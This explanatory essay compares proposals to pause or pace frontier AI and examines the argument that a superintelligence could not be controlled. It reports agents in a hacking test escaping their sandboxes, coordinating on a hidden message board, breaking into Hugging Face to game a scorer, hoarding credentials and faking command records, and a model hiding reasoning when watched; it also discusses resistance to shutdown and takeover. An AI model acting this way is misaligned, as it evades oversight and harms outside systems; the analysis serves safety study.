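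A stop can apply to one company, to every company in a country or to everyone. A company or country can pause unilaterally, without waiting for others to agree, or conditionally, beginning or continuing the pause only if named others pause too. A pause can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. With a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed, but the date may arrive before safety researchers have learnt much. With a condition, somebody has to decide whether it holds, and the condition may never be met.

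In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) similarly sorts pacing proposals by whether they are conditional, what safeguards they require, how they restrict the inputs to AI research, and what someone would have to verify.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They did not specify who would verify the pause or how to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4. The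 labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. His objection is therefore to the letter's timing, and it doesn't apply to a pause of the same design in 2026.

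The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. It has no end date, which makes it much stricter in that respect than the 2023 letter. But it covers less, because labs could keep training models far more capable than today's as long as these fell short of superintelligence. The signatories left open who would decide that a consensus existed and who would enforce the ban.

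A draft treaty from November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, fills many of these gaps. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, less than outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4. Further training of existing models would face a stricter limit. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Monitors would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips. People could keep using today's AI applications, and the restrictions would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks.

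The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own plan for an international deal, calls MIRI's draft "Plan S". In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, group members Larsen and Dean (2026) treat Plan S as one of the more durable arrangements that a temporary slowdown could lead to.

### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

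The statement would not stop anything by itself. Its signatories say that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist. They do not say what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should check it. These omissions probably made it easier for people with different aims to sign. Amodei considers a pause undesirable, whereas Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Sutskever signed but warned that pacing works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

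Members of the AI Futures Project responded within about a week with proposals for the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, a pause is a strong form of pacing, which is not how Amodei uses the word.

### Amodei's five principles

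In the September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing means companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming it, rather than halting model training or technical progress. He set out three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards first, because passing laws takes time. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports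 that his possible global measures included a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

He put numbers on the speed limit in November, when he proposed five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of them at length, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises all five:

1. Risk assessments. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
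2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly employee-like access would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
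5. Pacing the frontier. A company could not train or deploy a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

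The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

Risk assessments, tests and evaluators mainly produce information, and their value depends on what the government does with it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports all three but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and another that it actually uses. The speed limit and the capability thresholds would instead restrict what companies do.

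### The waiting period

Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are mundane uses that labs have made of AI models for years, such as making the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient. At the other is full automation without human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI" and considers dangerous for any company to attempt. A law needs to draw a line somewhere in between, and Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

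The restriction covers only one use of the model. During the waiting period, the company could continue its research with human staff and older models. Amodei compares this period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day delay. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the delay over time. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

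A 60-day wait before a lab can use a new model for research delays its progress by less than 60 days, because the lab can keep working with the old model. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it 2.5 times as fast. Sixty days of work with the old model then achieve as much as 48 days with the new one, so the wait sets the lab back 12 days. If the new model made research four times as fast as without AI, the wait would set the lab back 30 days. Waiting periods therefore delay progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when recursive self-improvement is most worrying. But the delays from successive waits also compound, because a delayed model starts helping to build its successors later.

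Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, he estimates delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. The two sets of results agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so one does not independently confirm the other. Lifland also assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which he describes as generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could try to avoid the rule by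 making many modest upgrades.

These estimates are a problem for Amodei, who wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, as they stand, would not add that much time. But they modelled only the initial waiting period, not an agency extending it or a threshold that blocks training altogether.

Larsen and Dean prefer to limit the compute used for capabilities research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research. It would disclose this figure, an independent auditor would verify it, and the company would shift most of that compute to serving customers and to safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up stronger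 measures.

A waiting period may also need this kind of monitoring. Lifland points out that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Anthropic's exemption for safety research adds a difficulty, because safety work such as a better method for making a model follow instructions can also make the model more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

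### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published a proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman want common standards based on two principles: there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

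Altman and Brockman would limit AI capabilities because a system vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if alignment succeeded and its aims were good. They would let the limits rise over time and leave society to decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence.

For the first threshold, they propose criteria based on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Rodriguez gives the example of OpenAI's Astra, which wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading.

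#### Perplexity

A threshold needs a measure, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The more probable it considered the tokens that actually came next, the lower its perplexity. For a passage of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next at step *i*,

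perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and one model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 12.5%. Their product is 0.0625, the square root of that is 0.25, and the perplexity is 1/0.25, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, so its perplexity is 2.

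In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity for several of the company's models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1. The gap between the first ChatGPT and a model that can do research mathematics looks tiny on this scale.

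Pachocki favors perplexity because he thinks a model's new abilities mostly come from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, while later techniques draw out what is already there. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but labs have used perplexity for years. He expects more transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. He also thinks that AI might produce many pretraining improvements in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would be unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's tools for reading models' written reasoning.

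Amodei's waiting period restrains the process by which AI improves AI, while Pachocki's limit would restrain the capability that results, whether people or machines did the research. The two could work together. The limit would cover a company that reached a dangerous capability with little help from AI, and the waiting period would cover one that made its research much faster before it reached the limit.

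Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of capability, because a lab that finds a more efficient way to train a model can make it more capable without using more compute. A METR employee makes this point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. A compute ceiling like the one in MIRI's treaty would have to fall over time to keep capabilities constant, whereas a perplexity limit would account for gains in training efficiency.

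Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across labs, since they train on different data and test on different text. Mint's *Explained* adds that a fair comparison requires the models to split text into tokens in the same way. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores because they come from its internal code. Pachocki hopes that labs can find a way to translate between their measurements if they commit to transparency.

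Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining. A model becomes much more capable when it works through a problem step by step, but its perplexity does not fall. A rule that limits perplexity would therefore have a serious gap. If the 2023 letter had succeeded and regulators had used GPT-4's perplexity as the limit, labs might still have been allowed to develop the first reasoning models, because GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps and later training built on that ability. Regulators would have to detect such gains with "other evaluations", which are the same benchmarks that perplexity was meant to improve on.

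The other weaknesses make scores hard to interpret. Predicting text is not a task that anyone cares about, so a score is little help in judging what a model could do to a hospital's computers. Perplexity also has an unknown minimum, because even a perfect model could not always predict what a person will write next. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A rule that allowed the same improvement every year would therefore allow larger gains in intelligence each year.

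A limit would also change the labs' incentives. Labs want a low score today, but a lab close to the limit would want a higher one and could get it by testing its model on text that is hard to predict.

OpenAI has not named a first threshold. Pachocki forecasts that new capabilities may appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not propose that range as the limit. Altman and Brockman do not name anyone who would check compliance or any penalty for crossing a threshold. They accept that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. NDTV Profit reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

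### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | Trigger | End | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | None, immediate | After at least six months | Nobody named |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | None, immediate | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Nobody named |
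| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Countries in a coalition led by the US and China | The treaty taking effect | When development no longer carries catastrophic risks | Monitors who track chips |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not stated | Not stated | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but capability gains slow down | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Not stated | When safeguards have caught up | Embedded evaluators |
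| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | US frontier companies | A significantly more capable model | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Government and embedded evaluators |
| Amodei, November 2026: thresholds | Training or deploying a model | US frontier companies | A capability threshold | Matching gains in safety and security | Government and embedded evaluators |
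| Anthropic's trial | Using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | A model that advances the frontier | After 14 days | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress beyond a capability limit | Frontier developers | A threshold not yet named | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Nobody named |

Apart from MIRI's treaty, the proposals that would stop the most AI development give the least detail about who would check compliance. This is partly because the letter and the statement are short texts written to attract signatures. Amodei's principles include more mechanisms for checking compliance, but the only pause in them with a specified length lasts two or three months.

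### Whether pacing only delays the same outcome

Critics who want a halt object that slower pacing still leads to the same outcome. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, though he thinks the driver needs to stop. After learning that the wait in Anthropic's trial was 14 days, he changed the figure to 85. He calculates that even if people lost control only after six more generations of models, and no progress occurred during each wait, the trial would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

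This objection is strong against a waiting period, which ends whether or not anyone has solved a safety problem. It is weaker against capability thresholds. If a company could never show that its safeguards were sufficient, Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's limits would keep it from going further, at least on paper.

But Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that they would work that way in practice. He considers rules that require a company to halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so he expects companies to continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. He also points out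 that waiting to stop until danger is near leaves no margin if the means of stopping are weaker than expected.

Westover's argument shows that a threshold is no more reliable than the standard of proof it depends on. The argument is also a problem for supporters of prohibition. The ban proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would end after a broad scientific consensus on safety, and scientists would have to reach that consensus with the same immature science. However, they would be under less commercial pressure, and the ban would stay in force while they disagreed.

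### Whether a prohibition can define what it forbids

One objection to a prohibition is that it cannot define what it forbids. A criminal law has to let a company know in advance whether its next training run is legal. But the usual definitions of superintelligence differ on whether it includes a system that does all computer work better than anyone but cannot fix a pipe. They also describe what a finished system can do, which the developer may not know before training it. Pachocki says that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A ban worded like Bostrom's definition might therefore apply only after someone had built the system it was meant to prevent.

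Lawmakers can avoid this by banning something easier to measure. Drink-driving laws often set a blood alcohol limit instead of requiring proof that a particular driver was unfit to drive. MIRI's ceiling on training compute works the same way. A company can tell before a training run begins whether it is allowed, but the ceiling also bans many harmless runs and becomes less protective as training methods improve. A lower ceiling leaves a wider margin for such improvements but prohibits more useful work.

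So a prohibition can be made precise, but it would then also cover systems much weaker than superintelligence. Supporters who only want to stop machines that surpass everyone at everything would have to accept those restrictions.

Pacing has the same difficulty, because Amodei's waiting period requires someone to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities and which research enhances capabilities. A mistake would matter less than under a ban, since the wait would last only a few months. But his thresholds and OpenAI's could block a model for years, and nobody has defined those either.

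### When "pause" and "no pause" mean the same policy

Amodei rejects pausing AI development, but under his principles the government could stop a company from training a model until its safeguards improved, which is a pause for that company. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI, but its chief scientist proposes a limit that developers would not cross until they could monitor models better. This would pause part of their work for as long as that took, and would amount to a prohibition if nobody ever managed it.

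Some people who want a pause would settle for something close to this. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In the meantime, he supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the waiting period, but asks for a longer one.

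The largest remaining disagreement is probably about timing. The 2023 signatories wanted to stop immediately, as Lifland does now, whereas Amodei and OpenAI would let work continue until a model reached a threshold. Leicht thinks an early stop is risky because developers might resume later in a worse position.

It is also unclear how much of the opposition to a pause depends on who takes part. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting one: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason would largely disappear if authoritarian states paused too. Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes he would not, in which case Amodei's opposition rests on the other two reasons and the disagreement over a pause is real.

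The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but has written against a strategy he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which companies, employees and countries should stop whether or not others do. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz attacks his arguments at length but says his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they may first appear. Both want everyone to stop together, but they disagree about what a company should do if the others refuse.

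## The argument that superintelligence could not be controlled

Many people who want a halt think that humanity would lose control of a superintelligence, so that nobody could correct it, restrain it or shut it down. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build a superintelligence with methods that are now in sight.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system the aims they intend, or check that they have.
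3. A superintelligence with other aims would have both reason and ability to resist correction.
4. The first failure could be irreversible.
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence until premise 2 is false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, hold the strong form of this argument. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat its premises as close to certain if AI is built with anything like today's methods. MIRI's *The Problem*, an online introduction to the same position, puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Soares allows that luck might prevent extinction. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compares the book's title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he says,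 but the driver should stop before the passengers debate the exact odds.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, hold a weaker form of the argument, in which the premises are likely enough to make the risk intolerable. Hinton has called 10% a reasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, though in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writes that many AI researchers now see at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence.

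The weaker form can hold even when there is a lot of doubt about each premise. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, premise 2 60% if premise 1 is true, and each of the other two 50% if the ones before it are true. The chance of an irreversible failure is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12%. To reach 90%, the four probabilities would have to average about 97%, so the strong form leaves very little room for doubt about any premise.

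### Whether today's methods lead to superintelligence

LeCun doubts premise 1, at least for large language models. One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error at each token, *e*, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance. But reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, so the assumption that they can never recover no longer holds. LeCun's other doubts, about whether such models understand the physical world and remember what they learn, have held up better. For example, GPT-5 scored almost zero on storing new memories.

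The psychologist Steven Pinker has a broader doubt, because he sees intelligence as a collection of mechanisms for solving particular problems and not as a quantity that can be extrapolated from mice to people to machines. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that abilities in AI models rise together, and cites a study in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. He also points out that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making blunders such as failing to add one trophy to two, but they soon did. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect this just below human level. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know where progress will level off, though it doesn't show that the next few generations of models will surpass human level.

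MIRI argues that AI tends to pass through the human range quickly. In three days, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any person. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because it has exact rules and a program can play millions of games against itself. Nobody has a simulator in which an AI can practise running a pharmaceutical company. Premise 1 doesn't require a sudden jump, though. As Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle* points out, Yudkowsky and Soares need only assume that systems keep improving until they overtake people in every domain.

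LeCun does expect machines to surpass people eventually, and he is working on a different design that would plan using an internal model of the world. He thinks it would also be easier to control, because engineers would build its objectives and guardrails into it. If his design worked, premise 1 would be true after all, and the disagreement would then be about whether engineers could choose the right objectives.

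### Whether developers can choose a system's aims

MIRI divides the problem in premise 2 into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers train on behaviour and have no method for putting a particular goal into a model or checking that it is there.

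The argument's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and a sex drive, and they now make junk food and use contraception. Similarly, a model might acquire aims that match the developer's during training but diverge from them later. The analogy is limited because AI developers can, to some extent, look ahead, read a model's reasoning and change their methods after a bad result, none of which natural selection could do. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions first and then build on them.

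In his November essay, Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

Both sides agree that a careless developer is more dangerous than a careful one, but they disagree about how much a careful developer can do. Soares compares the labs' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which help but don't make the elixir of immortality work. Engineers can make a nuclear reactor safer because physicists understand what makes a chain reaction run away. AI developers have no comparable theory of what determines a model's aims, so Amodei's claim depends partly on discoveries researchers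 have not yet made. It also depends on every company that can build such a system being careful, since one careless developer could cause the disaster the others avoid.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also disputes the assumption that an AI would pursue one narrow goal. He argues that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn to predict. Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence with a hundred simple goals would still have a use for every available resource. That is a good answer about the number of goals, but it doesn't address their content, which would matter a great deal if the humanlike mixture included real concern for people. It is harder to say whether such concern would survive the later stages of training, in which developers reward models for completing tasks.

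### Whether developers can learn from weaker systems

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building modest versions, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. By this reasoning, developers learn from each generation of AI models how to align the next, which is only slightly more capable. The Indian Express reports that Amodei, in his September essay, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

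MIRI argues that aligning a superintelligence has a "first critical try" because some problems may not appear until a system is powerful enough to take over, when a failed test would be a catastrophe. It compares testing a weaker system to judging a candidate for high office by how they use power in a board game while they know you are watching. The candidate will behave well whether or not they would abuse real power.

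Safety tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them, even if the models pass more often. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or hostile. A safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a hostile model that is bad at hiding its aims passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.20), or about 83%. If a hostile model could instead recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to about 51%.

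The step-by-step approach still has some merit. MIRI accepts that the first models to deceive their testers do it badly, which gives developers time to catch and study deception. Whether that is enough depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, and on whether the labs act on what they find.

### Whether a system with other aims would resist

Premise 3 is that such a system would have a reason to resist correction. The reasoning, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "instrumental convergence", is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, with fewer people interfering, and without anyone switching the system off or changing its goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are fast and reliable and that leave few decisions to anyone else.

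The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of this argument makes sense only if the AI really wants things, which Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss as a question about the meaning of a word. MIRI doesn't think the argument requires the AI to have desires. It calls a system "goal-oriented" if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome, and gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats everyone whether or not it wants to. But Stockfish never tries to stop its owner from closing the laptop, because its calculations include nothing outside the chessboard. The example therefore supports MIRI's view that desires aren't necessary, but doesn't show when a system would start to treat its own shutdown as an obstacle.

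The argument also assumes that the system would be able to resist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They also expect organisations to withhold important decisions from AI systems until the systems have proved reliable at less important ones. In the meantime, people can limit what each system may access, audit it and build in ways to stop it.

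MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as people, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, just as a car that went a hundred times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But it expects they would need fewer experiments because they would plan carefully and run simulations, as the designers of space probes do.

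How much power this speed would give an AI depends largely on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes 90% of the time needed to develop a technology and becomes ten thousand times as fast, development overall becomes about ten times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, development becomes only twice as fast. A tenfold lead might be enough to win a conflict, while a twofold lead would give people much longer to respond. Nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, and the share probably differs between software, where experiments are quick, and medicine, where they are slow.

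Some people hope that even a hostile superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with humanity. The economist David Ricardo showed that a country that is better at producing everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this holds only while trade benefits the stronger side more than force would, and notes that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars.

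### Whether people could recover from a failure

Most technological failures are partial. A rogue AI might shut down a hospital network or trigger a recession and still leave people in charge, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise making society more resilient. Amodei warned in September 2026 that misaligned agents might, within six to 12 months, create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but people could recover from it.

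Soares thinks that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that nobody would get a second chance once an AI could succeed. People might get a warning from a recoverable failure first if a hostile AI overestimated its chances and acted too early, but one that judged its chances well would wait. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for a patient system that is far ahead of all others, and weaker if capabilities grow slowly and many flawed systems come before the dangerous one.

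### The Hugging Face intrusion

Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a method for judging safety decisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It notes that engineers can measure a well-understood system directly but may have to rely on theoretical arguments in highly uncertain cases. Those arguments still need to be grounded in evidence, and the events of 2026 provide some of it.

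In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or any way to contact each other. It had also relaxed some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

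METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, agents had found a cheat that worked for the whole test. But they wrongly concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

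This is strong evidence for premise 2 as applied to present models. OpenAI did not intend any of it, though its training may have contributed. The company found that complex cheating had become more frequent during an earlier training run, which had reinforced it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on anyway.

The intrusion also gives premise 3 some support. Several agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had told them to, and the goal was only to pass a test. If MIRI's argument is right, systems with ordinary goals should show this kind of behaviour.

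Other findings are more reassuring. Greenblatt says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what a command had done, but those the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot. The agents also got in each other's way, and OpenAI began shutting them down after a security alert on 19 July. Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A developer can remove impossible tasks or reward agents for giving up. A system with a hidden long-term plan would be much harder to fix, but nothing in the investigation suggests that these agents had one. However, the investigation mainly covered a single week and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

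Someone on Narayanan and Kapoor's side would naturally see this as a security problem at OpenAI, since the agents used exposed login details and flaws that better engineering might have removed. That is a fair point, but the agents got into Hugging Face's servers without any organisation deciding to trust them with access. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of gradual, supervised access less reassuring.

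The intrusion also shows how learning from weaker systems can go wrong. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon made a new board. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company did learn, but only after the attack, when it quarantined the main model involved, delayed training and increased its monitoring.

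In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the intrusion a major warning shot and perhaps the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to a similar incident involving Anthropic's AI rather than OpenAI's, in which the agents manipulated people.

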